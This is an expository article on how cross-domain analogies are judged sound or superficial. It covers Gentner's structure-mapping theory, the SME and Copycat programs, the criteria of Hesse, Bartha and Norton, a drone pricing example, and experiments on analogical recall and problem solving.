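# How reliably language models judge whether a cross-domain analogy holds

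## What is an analogy, and how does structure-mapping theory explain it?

An analogy compares two cases that share a pattern of relations, even when the things in them look nothing alike. The psychologist Dedre Gentner noted in *The Structure of Analogical Models in Science* (1980) that analogies have a mixed record in science. Water waves help to explain light, but comparing chemical processes to life processes such as putrefaction is misleading.

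Gentner and Forbus (2025) introduce the subject with an analogy from law. When the US Supreme Court struck down parts of the Voting Rights Act in 2013, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected that dropping a working protection against discrimination was like throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are still dry. To judge whether this analogy holds, an AI model has to work out what the two cases have in common, which is a protection whose success hides the need for it. The model also has to determine whether the Act was in fact what kept discrimination down, and the umbrella case provides no evidence about that.

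A language model is a program that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what text comes next. A prompt is the text that a user gives the model, including any instructions and examples. Developers can also fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Unlike a prompt, fine-tuning changes the model itself. A reasoning model is a language model with extra training in writing out intermediate steps before it answers.

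### Attributes and relations

Every analogy uses a familiar case, the source, to reason about another case, the target. Gentner's papers call the source the "base". In Ginsburg's analogy, the umbrella in the rain was the source and the Act was the target. An attribute is a property of one thing, such as the sun being yellow or hot. A relation links two or more things, as when the sun attracts a planet or a puncture causes a leak.

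Two cases have surface similarity when their objects, wording or topic are alike, and structural similarity when their relations, especially causal ones, form the same pattern. Either can occur without the other, so a comparison can look convincing and still be wrong. An analogy is sound, or holds, if the target has the relation that the conclusion depends on. It is superficial if it rests on surface similarity and the target lacks that relation. Researchers also distinguish near analogies, between cases with similar surface content, from far analogies, between cases with dissimilar content. A comparison of one voting law with another would be near, while the umbrella analogy is far. Distance alone does not make an analogy sound or superficial.

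### Structure-mapping theory

In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) argued that counting what two cases share works for judging ordinary likeness but not analogy. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to drive something else. It doesn't matter to the analogy that both tend to be cylindrical, or that they differ in size and substance. Similarly, 3:6::2:4 is no better an analogy than 3:6::200:400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, because all that matters is that the second number in each pair is twice the first.

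Her theory therefore starts from a description of each case that keeps attributes and relations apart. The notation is that of logic: a predicate, followed by the things it applies to. An attribute takes one thing and a relation takes two or more. A relation can also take whole statements in place of things, and Gentner calls such a relation higher-order. CAUSE is the main example, since what it links is one fact to another. Somebody's knowledge of the solar system, and a sketchier knowledge of the atom as the physicist Ernest Rutherford pictured it, might look like this:

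```
Solar system (source)
  YELLOW(sun)
  HOTTER-THAN(sun, planet)
  MORE-MASSIVE-THAN(sun, planet)
  ATTRACTS(sun, planet)
  REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun)
  CAUSE[ATTRACTS(sun, planet), REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun)]

Atom (target)
  MORE-MASSIVE-THAN(nucleus, electron)
  ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron)
  REVOLVES-AROUND(electron, nucleus)
```

To interpret "the atom is like the solar system", a listener pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons. The listener then discards attributes, such as the sun's yellow color, and tries to keep the relations. If there are too many relations to keep, the listener prefers those that belong to a connected system.

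Two constraints govern the pairing, and Gentner and Forbus illustrate both with two sentences: "Fido chased Fluffy" and "Fluffy chased Squeaky." The first constraint, parallel connectivity, requires that when two relations match, their participants also match role by role. Matching the two chases therefore pairs Fido with Fluffy, as chasers, and Fluffy with Squeaky, as the chased. The second constraint, one-to-one mapping, allows each thing in the source at most one partner in the target. Because Fluffy in the first sentence is already paired with Squeaky, she can't also be paired with Fluffy in the second, which is the pairing surface similarity would suggest first.

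The preference for connected systems is the part of the theory that does the most work. Gentner calls it systematicity. The sun is both more massive than a planet and hotter than a planet, and the two statements have exactly the same form, yet people carry the first over to the atom and leave the second behind. Her explanation is that mass belongs to a set of facts that constrain one another. Weaken the attraction and the distance grows. Make the planet the heavier body and the sun has to go round the planet. Two lines of physics express these dependencies:

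```
Solar system:  F = G × m(sun) × m(planet) / R²      = m(sun) × a(sun)         = m(planet) × a(planet)
Atom:          F = k × q(nucleus) × q(electron) / R² = m(nucleus) × a(nucleus) = m(electron) × a(electron)
```

Here F is the size of the force, R is the distance, m is mass, a is acceleration, q is the size of the electric charge, and G and k are constants. The two lines have the same form. Temperature appears in neither, so HOTTER-THAN isn't connected to the other relations and is left out of the analogy.

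Systematicity selects which facts an analogy carries over by their structure alone. Gentner takes the analogy "heat is like water", used to explain how a warm house loses heat in cold weather, and imagines a listener who knows that a vessel of water has a lid on top and that a puncture causes the water to flow out. The listener should carry over the second fact. Systematicity favours it because a causal statement contains other statements and so has a deeper structure than a bare spatial fact. Gentner rejects a rule that favours causes, because analogies are not confined to causes, and a rule that favours whatever is appropriate, because analogies can also convey inappropriate ideas.

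Once the two cases are aligned, whatever in the source connects to the shared system but has no counterpart in the target becomes a candidate inference. In the lists above, the atom lacks a CAUSE statement. Swapping in the paired names produces one:

```
CAUSE[ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron), REVOLVES-AROUND(electron, nucleus)]
```

The listener has now inferred something about the atom that its description did not contain. Such inferences make analogy useful but also risky, because they are guesses.

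The same distinctions sort analogies from other kinds of comparison. The examples in this table are Gentner's.

| Kind of comparison | Shared attributes | Shared relations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | Many | Many | Another star system is like our solar system |
| Analogy | Few | Many | The atom is like the solar system |
| Mere appearance | Many | Few | A sunflower looks like the sun |
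| Anomaly | Few | Few | Coffee is like the solar system |

A comparison moves gradually from literal similarity to analogy as the objects become less alike. A mere-appearance match can be appealing, but according to Gentner it has very little explanatory power. It is the simplest kind of bad match that a person judging analogies has to catch.

### The Structure-Mapping Engine

Because structure-mapping theory depends only on form, a computer can apply it. *The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) describes a program, SME, that takes two lists of statements and returns the possible mappings between them, each with a score.

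SME first pairs every relation in the source with every relation of the same name in the target, then pairs the things that fill the same roles in those relations. Quantities with different names, such as pressure and temperature, can also be paired if they fill the same role in a larger match. These pairings can contradict one another. SME then discards any pair whose arguments fail to match and merges the rest into the largest sets that respect one-to-one mapping and parallel connectivity. Each set is a complete interpretation of the analogy. For each set, SME produces candidate inferences by copying to the target the source statements that are connected to the matched part but have no counterpart.

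The program scores mappings last. A match between two statements gets points for local features, such as 0.5 for having the same predicate, and the program adds 80 per cent of the match's score to the matches between its arguments. A pair of objects at the bottom of a deep causal structure therefore receives support from every level above it, which is how the program implements systematicity. A mapping's score is the sum of its matches' scores.

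SME found three mappings between the solar system and the atom. The best, which scored 6.03, was the textbook mapping, with the sun matched to the nucleus and the planet to the electron. From it, the program inferred that the difference in mass between the nucleus and the electron, together with their attraction, causes the electron to revolve around the nucleus. The second mapping kept the same pairs of objects but matched the difference in temperature between the sun and the planet to the difference in mass between the nucleus and the electron. It scored 4.04 because the description of the solar system included no consequences of the temperature difference. The third mapping scored 1.87 and matched the sun's mass to the electron's.

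Requiring matched relations to have the same name greatly reduces the number of possible mappings. In a small comparison of water flow with heat flow, SME's usual rules produced 14 local matches and 3 mappings. When Falkenhainer and colleagues let any predicate match any other, they got 74 local matches and 26 mappings. Four of those mappings tied for first place, so structure alone no longer picked out one reading.

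They also ran the program, SME, on short stories. In one, a hawk gives some of her feathers to a hunter who has just shot at her and missed, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. One companion story had the same plot, with countries and computers in place of hawk and feathers. The other had an eagle, a sportsman and feathers, but the sportsman kills the eagle despite her gift. Under the rules for analogy, SME gave the countries story 22.4 and the eagle story 16.8. Under rules based only on appearance, the eagle story scored higher, 7.7 to 6.4. So a purely formal procedure can distinguish a structural match from a superficial one, though under the analogy rules the superficial match still scored three-quarters as high as the structural one.

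### Who supplies the description?

SME's designers had to translate each of those stories from English into a list of statements such as CAUSE and PROMISE, and they acknowledged that the translation leaves a good deal of choice. The main limitation of the approach is that someone has to decide what the relations are before the program can align them. A person who already knows the intended analogy may unintentionally write two descriptions that fit.

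Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, showed that whether two situations match can depend on how each is represented. Joe Biden called himself a bridge to a future generation of leaders, and people easily see the likeness to the Golden Gate Bridge. But if the Golden Gate is written as a relation among three things (the bridge, San Francisco and Marin County) and Biden's bridge as a relation between two (Biden and the future generation), they no longer match, even though only the notation has changed.

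Mitchell has a stake in this argument because in the 1980s she and Douglas Hofstadter began building a rival program, Copycat, on the idea that seeing the structure of a situation is part of making the analogy. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argued for the strongest form of this idea, that perception cannot be separated from other thinking even in principle, so no model of analogy may assume a separate component that produces finished descriptions.

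Copycat works on strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to? Almost everyone says ijl, replacing the last letter with its successor. *The Copycat Project* (Hofstadter and Mitchell, 1995) gives a harder problem: if aabc changes to aabd, what should ijkk change to? Applying the rule rigidly gives ijkl, which strikes most people as crude because it breaks up the double k. Treating kk as a single unit gives ijll. A few people notice that the double letter is at the left end of aabc but at the right end of ijkk. They pair aa with kk and c with i, read the second string backwards, and replace i with its predecessor to get hjkk. In Hofstadter and Mitchell's term, the concept of letter has "slipped" into group in ijll. In hjkk, rightmost has slipped into leftmost and successor into predecessor.

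The program reaches such answers by building its description as it runs. It has a network of about 60 concepts, in which the distance between two concepts represents how easily one can replace the other, and these distances change during a run. Small routines, chosen partly at random, propose groups within a string and links between strings. What the program has found so far affects which concepts become active, and the active concepts affect what it finds next. Whether the program treats kk as one object or two depends on the string beside it, whereas with SME someone would have had to decide that beforehand.

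Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, replied that building a description and mapping it do interleave, but that researchers can still study them separately. They pointed out that SME's inputs usually include irrelevant facts and misleading matches, that some of those inputs came from other programs, and that the problems Copycat solves are tiny by comparison. The complaint about hand-written inputs also applies less now, since Gentner and Forbus report that for the past two decades SME has mostly worked on descriptions that other systems produced from language, images or reasoning.

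A user who asks a language model whether an analogy holds gives it a paragraph of prose with no relations marked. The model has to extract the relations and align them at the same time, as Hofstadter's camp said people do. If its verdict is wrong, either step may be at fault, and finding out which requires separating the steps in the way Forbus and colleagues defended.

### Four tasks and two measures

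"Using an analogy" covers several tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another. Retrieval is recalling a source when given only the target. Mapping is aligning a given source with the target. Matching is choosing the best of several sources by comparing their mappings. Evaluation comes after these and is judging whether the inference is any good. According to *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025), the reasoner has to check that the mapping is structurally consistent, that its inferences do not contradict what is already known about the target, and, if the reasoner has a goal, that the inferences are relevant to it.

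Only the first of these checks concerns structure. Falkenhainer and colleagues stated that SME's score does not measure validity and that each candidate inference is a guess for something else to test. Gentner made the same distinction in a 1983 footnote, comparing mapping an analogy to parsing a sentence, since one can parse "Man bites dog" without believing it. A program or a person can therefore be excellent at mapping analogies but unable to judge whether they hold.

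Judging is a matter of accepting and rejecting, and two standard figures measure it:

```
precision = sound analogies accepted / all analogies accepted
recall    = sound analogies accepted / all sound analogies
```

Suppose a test contains 100 analogies, 40 of them sound, and a model accepts 60, including 36 of the sound ones. Its precision is 36/60, or 0.60, and its recall is 36/40, or 0.90. It misses only four sound analogies, but 24 of the 60 it accepts are unsound. A model that accepted everything would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.40, so high recall alone doesn't show good judgment. High precision alone doesn't either, because a model could score 1 by accepting a single obviously sound analogy and rejecting the other 99. Precision matters most to someone who plans to base an argument on the analogies a model accepts.

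Computing either figure requires first deciding which analogies are sound, and a good mapping does not show that an analogy is sound. The solar system maps onto the atom about as neatly as any source maps onto any target. But a student who carries the rest of the source across will conclude that electrons follow definite paths and attract one another, as planets do. Electrons have no such paths, and they repel one another. Even REVOLVES-AROUND, which the description of the atom took for granted, is false when read literally, because the electron in a hydrogen atom has no orbital angular momentum in its lowest energy state.

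## When does an analogy justify its conclusion?

Light is a wave, like sound, and sound needs a medium such as air to carry it. Nineteenth-century physicists concluded that light must have a medium too, which they called the ether, but the idea lost support after Einstein introduced relativity. The philosopher John Norton gives this example in *The Material Theory of Induction*, along with a similar one about heat. Heat passes from hotter bodies to cooler ones much as a fluid flows, so scientists took it for a substance whose total amount never changes. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat converts into work, which means the total amount of heat can change.

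As with the solar system and the atom, the mappings were sound. Each source even contained a causal relation that led to the conclusion. But the scientists were wrong about the target, and they would not have discovered this by aligning it more carefully with the source.

A better-connected mapping can even weaken an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example that counts against systematicity, Gentner's preference for matches that belong to a connected system. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple organisms might live on Mars, or might once have lived there. Mars is freezing today but was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so today's Mars matches Antarctica more fully. But cold makes life less likely, so early Mars is the more likely home for microbes, and the extra match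 weakens the argument. Paul Bartha, who wrote the entry, has a rival theory, but the example doesn't depend on it.

Some matches have no bearing on the conclusion. The relation "has the same colour as" between swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" between line segments. But this match gives no reason to infer that congruent line segments gather in groups, as swans of the same colour often do.

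### Horizontal and vertical relations

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because they have so much in common with the earth. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse introduced a way of laying out such arguments in 1966, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to Reid:

| | Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Orbits the sun | Orbits the sun |
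| Known | Has a moon | Has moons |
| Known | Turns on its axis | Turns on its axis |
| Known | Is subject to gravity | Is subject to gravity |
| Inferred | Supports life | May support life |

A horizontal relation, read across a row, is a likeness or difference between the two cases, while a vertical relation, read down a column, is for Hesse a causal link within one case. Reid's rows are correct, but nothing in the table connects the earth's moon or rotation with the presence of life there.

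Hesse accepted an analogical argument only if it met three requirements. First, the two cases must share observable features, not just a mathematical form. Second, the shared features must be causally related in the source to the feature that the argument infers in the target, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target. Third, no essential property or causal relation of the source may turn out to be missing from the target. The analogy between heat and a fluid failed the third requirement because the total amount of heat, unlike that of a fluid, does not stay constant as it flows.

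All three requirements exclude some good arguments. Norton points out that the first would count against the fruitful comparison between gravity and electrical force, which rests on a shared mathematical law. The second would have ruled out an argument by Benjamin Franklin, who in 1749 listed twelve features that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory. He knew of no causal link between those features and a thirteenth, attraction to metal points, but he predicted that lightning would have it too and called for an experiment to test this.

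The trouble with the third is the word "essential". A difference that ruins one conclusion may be irrelevant to another, as physicists found when they compared the atomic nucleus with a drop of liquid. Molecules inside a drop pull those at the surface inward, which gives the drop an energy proportional to its surface area. If a nucleus behaves the same way, part of its energy should grow with the surface area too:

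```
A = protons + neutrons        Z = protons
volume ∝ A,  so  surface energy ∝ A^(2/3)
the nucleus becomes unstable when Z²/A reaches about 42.2
uranium-238:  92²/238 ≈ 35.6
```

The limit exists because protons repel one another, and in a large enough nucleus their repulsion overcomes the surface tension. Uranium is close to the limit, so it should split easily, and it does. Norton reports that the physicists John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf tested the model against measurements and found that it reproduced the limit for fission well but put the nucleus's excited energy levels too far apart. Whether a pair of cases is sound therefore depends on the conclusion being drawn, since comparing the nucleus to a drop supports a conclusion about fission but not one about energy levels.

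### Bartha's two requirements

Bartha starts from the vertical relation. He restates his two requirements in *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020). The first, prior association, is that the arguer can state clearly how the source's known features lead to the feature in question. The second, potential for generalisation, is that there is no compelling reason to deny that the same connection could hold in the target.

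His simplest example comes from geometry. The square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter. By analogy, the cube should have the largest volume of all boxes with a given total edge length.

```
Rectangle:  x + y = c        area = x(c − x)           slope c − 2x = 0, so x = y = c/2
Box:        x + y + z = c    volume = xy(c − x − y)    conjecture: x = y = z = c/3
```

The prior association here is the proof for rectangles. It uses a formula for area, a fixed sum of sides and a theorem about where a function reaches its maximum. Boxes have a counterpart for each, so the conjecture is plausible, and it is also true. Counting the similarities between rectangles and boxes would not have helped to justify it.

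Bartha calls the features that the association uses "critical factors". An argument passes his test if the judge knows that at least one critical factor has a counterpart in the target and does not know of any that lacks one. Passing means only that the conclusion is a serious possibility and worth investigating. He defends this lenient standard with a thought experiment. Suppose someone knew no more about the source than she now knows about the target. She would be wrong to dismiss the conclusion about the source, because learning more might lead her to take it seriously. Her evidence about the target is just as good, so she should not dismiss the conclusion there either.

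The weakness of the standard is that it is easier to meet when the judge knows less about the target, because that judge will know of fewer missing factors.

### Norton's alternative

Norton doubts that any set of formal requirements can settle when an analogy justifies its conclusion, because each added requirement still leaves something to intuition. He thinks the inference is justified by a fact, which must cover both cases. In 1610 Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight. They grew and then merged with it, just as mountain peaks on earth catch the sun before the plains do. The fact that covers both cases is that straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows. Once Galileo had accepted this, he could infer from geometry alone that the moon had mountains, some of them four miles high. The earth was a convenient illustration, but he could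 equally have used a head turning in a room with one lantern, where the light reaches the tip of the nose first.

Bartha objects that people often discover the covering fact last, if they discover it at all. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms might emit light as a tuning fork emits sound, so they looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies in hydrogen's spectrum. The idea failed, and quantum theory later gave a different explanation. Bartha still considers the analogy a reasonable argument for its time. In *Author's responses* (2020), Norton answers that the supposed fact was false and the inference therefore a fallacy. He writes that he is concerned with what warrants a conclusion, not with how scientists find one.

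Bartha and Norton agree that no universal formula separates good analogies from bad ones. Hesse required vertical relations to be causal, but Bartha also accepts proofs, explanations, functions and statistical correlations, and Norton accepts any fact that warrants the inference. Bartha and Norton disagree more about what a good analogy achieves. For Bartha, a good analogy can have a false conclusion, because it only has to show that the conclusion deserves investigation. Norton's standard is closer to soundness. A strategist who has to choose which ideas to investigate before the facts are known needs Bartha's standard.

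### Drones, razors and jet engines

*Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* describes a drone maker that is considering charging customers for each hour of flight instead of selling them drones. The maker would still own and maintain the drones. The first comparison that comes to mind is with razors and blades, since both involve a durable product and a stream of later payments. A less obvious comparison is with "power by the hour", which Rolls-Royce pioneered for jet engines. According to the study, the manufacturer in that scheme owns the engine, earns in proportion to its use and bears operating risks that customers used to bear.

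The study treats Rolls-Royce as the better match. Which analogy holds still depends on what the drone maker wants to conclude:

| Source | Conclusion about the drone maker | Relation it needs | Does the target have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razors and blades | It can supply drones cheaply and profit from parts | Customers who use the product buy parts at a profit to the maker | No: the maker pays for the parts |
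| Razors and blades | Income will continue after a customer signs up | Continued use brings repeated payments | Yes: customers pay by the hour |
| Rolls-Royce | It will have more reason to build reliable drones | Breakdowns cost the maker money | Yes: it loses paid hours and pays for repairs |
| Rolls-Royce | Hourly fees will cover the cost of the fleet | Customers fly enough hours at the price | Unknown |

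All three philosophers would reject the plan to profit from parts. Hesse would find a real cause in the source, since shaving wears out blades and customers buy more. But that cause is essential to the razor business and absent from the drone business. Bartha would list profitable parts sales as a critical factor and find it missing. Norton would find no fact that covers both firms.

Hesse, Bartha and Norton would also agree about reliability. Jet engines and drones are both machines that fly and wear out, which should satisfy Hesse, and the same cause operates in both businesses. Bartha's critical factors, payment by the hour and responsibility for repairs, are both present. Norton would state directly that a firm has a reason to make its equipment reliable if it earns money only while the equipment runs and pays when it breaks. That fact applies to the drone maker independently of the Rolls-Royce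 case.

The cost of the fleet is harder to judge. Airlines keep their aircraft busy, whereas a drone that surveys crops might sit idle for months. If the maker does not know how much its customers would fly, the conclusion still passes Bartha's test and deserves a market study. The inference meets Norton's standard only if customers would in fact fly enough to cover the fleet's cost, which the maker cannot find out by thinking more about jet engines.

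Overlooking a missing relation can be expensive. According to the same study, Kodak successfully modelled its camera and film business on razors and blades, but then mistakenly treated digital images as analogous to film. Kodak had made its money from camera owners buying film, a relation that doesn't hold for digital cameras.

### What is left without the analogy?

An analogy used only to explain an idea or suggest a hypothesis doesn't have to pass these tests. If teachers compare the atom with the solar system and draw no conclusion from the comparison, there is no inference to check. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that the compound might relieve pain as morphine does, and tests on animals and then on people showed that it did.

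Other analogies have to support a conclusion. Archaeologists have interpreted odd marks on the necks of ancient Moche pots from Peru as signs of ownership, because potters there today use such marks to reclaim their work from a shared kiln. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that analogy may be the only way to learn about the past in such cases, though some archaeologists dispute this.

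People easily mistake one use of an analogy for another. In *Analogical Arguments in Persuasive and Deliberative Contexts*, Walton and Hyra (2018) discuss the distinction between a good analogy, which gives reasons for a claim, and an effective one, which gets an audience to accept it. A vivid explanation can persuade an audience without giving any reasons for the claim.

One way to find out whether an argument depends on an analogy is to remove the source, along with every statement that rests on it, and see whether the remaining reasons still adequately support the conclusion. The case for meperidine stopped depending on the comparison with morphine once the drug had been tested on animals and people, because the test results were adequate support without it. The archaeologists' argument still depends on the comparison with modern potters, since without it they have little reason to read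 the marks on the pots as signatures.

The removal test can mislead when an arguer has turned the analogy into a general principle. Liao (2024), in *The Distinctiveness Problem of Analogical Arguments*, discusses a court that held a steamboat company liable for money a passenger had lost from his cabin, as an innkeeper would have been. Some theorists would replace the comparison with the principle that anyone who offers overnight accommodation owes guests a duty of care, from which the ruling follows. Liao argues instead that the similarities have a logical role of their own. The comparison is dispensable if judges have independent grounds for the principle. But if their only ground is that it fits the inn, removing the inn also removes the support for the principle, so the argument still depends on the analogy.

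Whether an argument depends on an analogy is a separate question from whether the analogy holds. If people believed in the ether mainly because light seemed to resemble sound, their argument depended on an analogy that did not hold. The analogy with morphine held but is no longer needed. A drone maker's business plan might include the razor comparison alongside a proper forecast, in which case an editor could cut the comparison without weakening the plan. The danger arises when an argument depends on an analogy that nobody has checked, such as when a plan's only evidence of demand is that airlines pay Rolls-Royce by the hour.

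### Critical questions

Argumentation theorists, who study how people give and attack reasons, have turned some of these checks into questions for a critic to ask. In *Story Similarity in Arguments from Analogy*, Walton (2012) attaches three such questions to a simple scheme: two cases are similar and a claim is true in one, so it is true in the other.

1. Do the cases differ in ways that would weaken the similarity?
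2. Is the claim the right conclusion to draw even in the source?
3. Is there another case, also similar to the source, in which a different conclusion would be right?

His main example is an argument that Judith Jarvis Thomson published in 1971. A person wakes up to find that music lovers have kidnapped her and connected her kidneys to a famous violinist, who will die if she disconnects herself within nine months. Most people agree that she may disconnect herself, and Thomson used the case to argue that abortion is permissible. Critics have responded by asking the first question. The kidnapped person did nothing to cause her situation, so they think the analogy covers abortion after rape but not abortion in general.

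For the drone maker, the second question is whether hourly pricing has been profitable for Rolls-Royce. A possible answer to the third is a tool-hire firm whose customers treat the tools roughly because someone else pays for repairs. None of Walton's questions explicitly covers whether the shared features are relevant to the conclusion, which was the problem with Reid's moons. A list in *Types of induction*, from Oxford University Department for Continuing Education, does include that question.

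Walton and Hyra also describe a separate scheme for analogies about what to do, in which an action that was right in one situation is taken to be right in a similar one. They warn against acting on an analogy that someone offered only to get a claim accepted. The drone maker is deciding what to do, so its analogy also needs to be checked against the alternatives. Even if everything about Rolls-Royce carries over, the maker might earn more by selling its drones outright.

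### What the judge has to know

Language models can generate critical questions, but answering them requires facts. A competent judge first identifies the exact conclusion and the relation it needs, which a careful reader can usually do from the argument itself. The judge then has to establish that both the source and the target have that relation, and look for relevant differences that the arguer left out. A description of the target may simply assert the relation, as the description of the atom did with its orbiting electrons, so agreement between two texts is not enough to show that the relation holds.

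Logic handbooks make false analogies look easier to spot than they are. Norton observes that their examples seem obviously false because readers already understand the cases. A warning about weak analogies would hardly have helped a physicist in 1820 who believed that heat was a fluid. Engineers face the same difficulty with the Reynolds analogy, which lets them use the friction on a fluid flowing through a pipe to estimate how fast the fluid loses heat. They learned by measurement that it works roughly for gases in turbulent flow and fails for liquids.

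A well-read judge, human or language model, can bring in facts that someone else has recorded. But the descriptions of Rolls-Royce and the drone maker don't include the number of hours that customers will fly a new drone at a given price, and that number may not appear in any text until somebody surveys those customers or runs a trial.

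## How well do people tell sound analogies from superficial ones?

Psychologists have seldom tested whether people can establish the facts that an analogy depends on. Most of their experiments supply the facts in a short story and test whether people recall a useful source, can apply it, or see that two stories match in structure. People do well on some of these steps and badly on others, so there is no single human standard for a language model to match.

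### The fortress and the tumour

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) used a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker in which a doctor has to destroy an inoperable stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. One good answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only two of Duncker's 42 subjects thought of it, and the experimenter had prompted both.

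Some of Gick and Holyoak's students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but they contain mines that a small group can cross safely and a whole army would set off. The general divides his army and sends small groups down different roads at the same time. His story and the radiation problem share almost no objects, but in both, dividing the force makes each path safe, and the parts combine at the centre. The analogy holds because the effects of radiation do add up, even though the mines endanger the general's own troops while the rays endanger the patient. A standard treatment at the time already worked in much the same way, by rotating the source of the rays around the patient.

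Most people can apply the fortress analogy once they know it is there. In one experiment, the instructions told students that the fortress story might help, and they could reread it while they worked. Counting partial answers, 76 per cent proposed converging rays, compared with 8 per cent of students who had read no story.

A later experiment tested whether people would notice the analogy for themselves. The researchers had 27 students memorise three stories, including the fortress story, as if for a memory test, and then gave them the tumour problem. They told 12 of the students that one of the stories might contain a hint, without saying which, and 11 of them solved it. Of the 15 who got no hint, three solved it, and two of those gave only partial answers and said they had not thought of using the stories. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well, so the students without a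 hint had it in memory but failed to retrieve it.

A sample of 27 is small, but Bauernschmidt replicated the effect of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*. The gap between solution rates with and without the hint varies. When Gick and Holyoak removed the two irrelevant stories, 43 per cent of students solved the problem before any hint and 76 per cent solved it eventually. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) puts the usual solution rates at about 10 per cent with no story, 30 per cent with a story, and 75 per cent with a story and a hint.

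In *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak looked for ways to make people notice the analogy between a story and a new problem. Having people summarise a single story, or telling them its principle, helped little. Having them read two analogous stories and describe the similarities helped more. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) recount that people who drew a better general outline from the two stories were more likely to solve the new problem.

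### Reminding and rating

A person who solves the tumour problem has recalled the fortress story, mapped it onto the tumour and adapted the general's plan, so the solution rate doesn't measure any of these steps separately. Gentner and colleagues measured recall and judgment separately, using the same stories for both. In their second experiment, 36 students read 32 short stories. A week later they read 20 new ones and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. Another 20 people saw the stories in pairs and rated how sound each match was, from 1 to 5. The instructions described a sound match as one where someone who knew the first story could predict the end of the second from its start.

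Each new story shared simple events, such as an attack, with an old one. The pairs differed in whether they also shared characters and a causal plot. The examples below are matches for the story of the hawk and the hunter, which Falkenhainer and colleagues used to test SME.

| Shared besides simple events | Example | Mean soundness | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters and plot | An eagle wins over a sportsman with feathers | 4.41 | 56% |
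| Plot only | A country wins over its attacker with computers | 4.16 | 12% |
| Characters only | A sportsman shoots an eagle despite her earlier gift | 2.70 | 53% |
| Neither | A country attacks the neighbour that sold it computers | 2.58 | 9% |

Sharing characters raised recall by more than 40 percentage points, while sharing a plot had no significant effect on it. Soundness ratings rose by more than one and a half points when stories shared a plot, but did not change significantly when they shared characters. Across the 80 pairs, soundness and recall were almost uncorrelated (0.008). People often recalled stories that they would have rated as poor guides.

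To test whether forgetting the plots could explain this result, the researchers had 27 more students read the original stories and, a week later, choose which of two new stories best matched each one. When both options had the right characters, students picked the one with the right plot 82 per cent of the time. When neither did, they picked it 55 per cent of the time, which is about chance. The students still remembered the plots, but they needed familiar characters to recall them.

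The high ratings for shared plots are limited evidence of good judgment, because each story states what caused what. Someone comparing a drone maker with Rolls-Royce has to find out the causes. Gentner and colleagues established that people recognise structural similarity when the text states both structures.

### Analogies that people produce themselves

Politicians and scientists draw analogies from their own knowledge, not from a story an experimenter gave them a week earlier. *Constraints on the production and evaluation of analogies* (Blanchette and Dunbar, 1998) asked people to imagine they were consultants to a campaign for or against eliminating a government's budget deficit, and to produce as many analogies as they could in 20 minutes. They produced 262, most of which shared a systematic structure with the deficit problem. Only 27 per cent used sources with high surface similarity,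 such as family budgets and mortgages. The rest came from subjects outside money and politics.

This seems to contradict the recall experiments, but differences between the tasks could explain the results. When the same two researchers later had people retrieve sources from a supplied set, surface similarity largely determined what they retrieved. An instruction to produce analogies is itself a hint to search for them, much like the one that helped Gick and Holyoak's students. People writing for a campaign can also discard a poor comparison before anyone sees it.

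The two percentages also measure different things. Gentner and colleagues reported how often people recalled a source that they were known to have in memory. Blanchette and Dunbar reported what share of the finished analogies were distant, and nobody knows how many close and distant sources their participants had to draw on. Suppose that for every close source with the right structure, a person knows 13 distant ones, and recalls each kind at the rate in the table above:

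```
close:     1 × 0.56 = 0.56 recalled
distant:  13 × 0.12 = 1.56 recalled
distant share = 1.56 / (0.56 + 1.56) ≈ 74%
```

The number 13 is only an illustration, but it isn't absurd, because few things resemble a government deficit on the surface and many could share some structure with it. So people could miss most distant analogies and still produce mainly distant ones.

*Challenging the superficial similarities superiority account for analogical retrieval* (Raynal, Clément and Sander, 2017) reports that Trench and Minervino raised this objection in 2015 and added that participants might have invented their sources instead of remembering them. When Trench and Minervino controlled for both, people again retrieved close analogies more often. *Surface matches prevail over distant analogs during retrieval* (Minervino and Trench, 2024) found a similar result with popular films and public events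 that participants already knew.

People sometimes recall structural matches more often than superficial ones. Raynal and colleagues wrote stories about familiar social situations. In one, a pizza seller gets rid of a competitor by kindly giving him a better recipe. Its structural match was about a student who gives her rival in love advice on clothes. Three other stories shared surface features with the pizza story but not its plot. Of the recalls that the researchers compared, 85 per cent were of the structural match. They suggest that adults are experts in everyday social life and so store such events by their gist. But their participants had read the stories only minutes earlier, not a week before.

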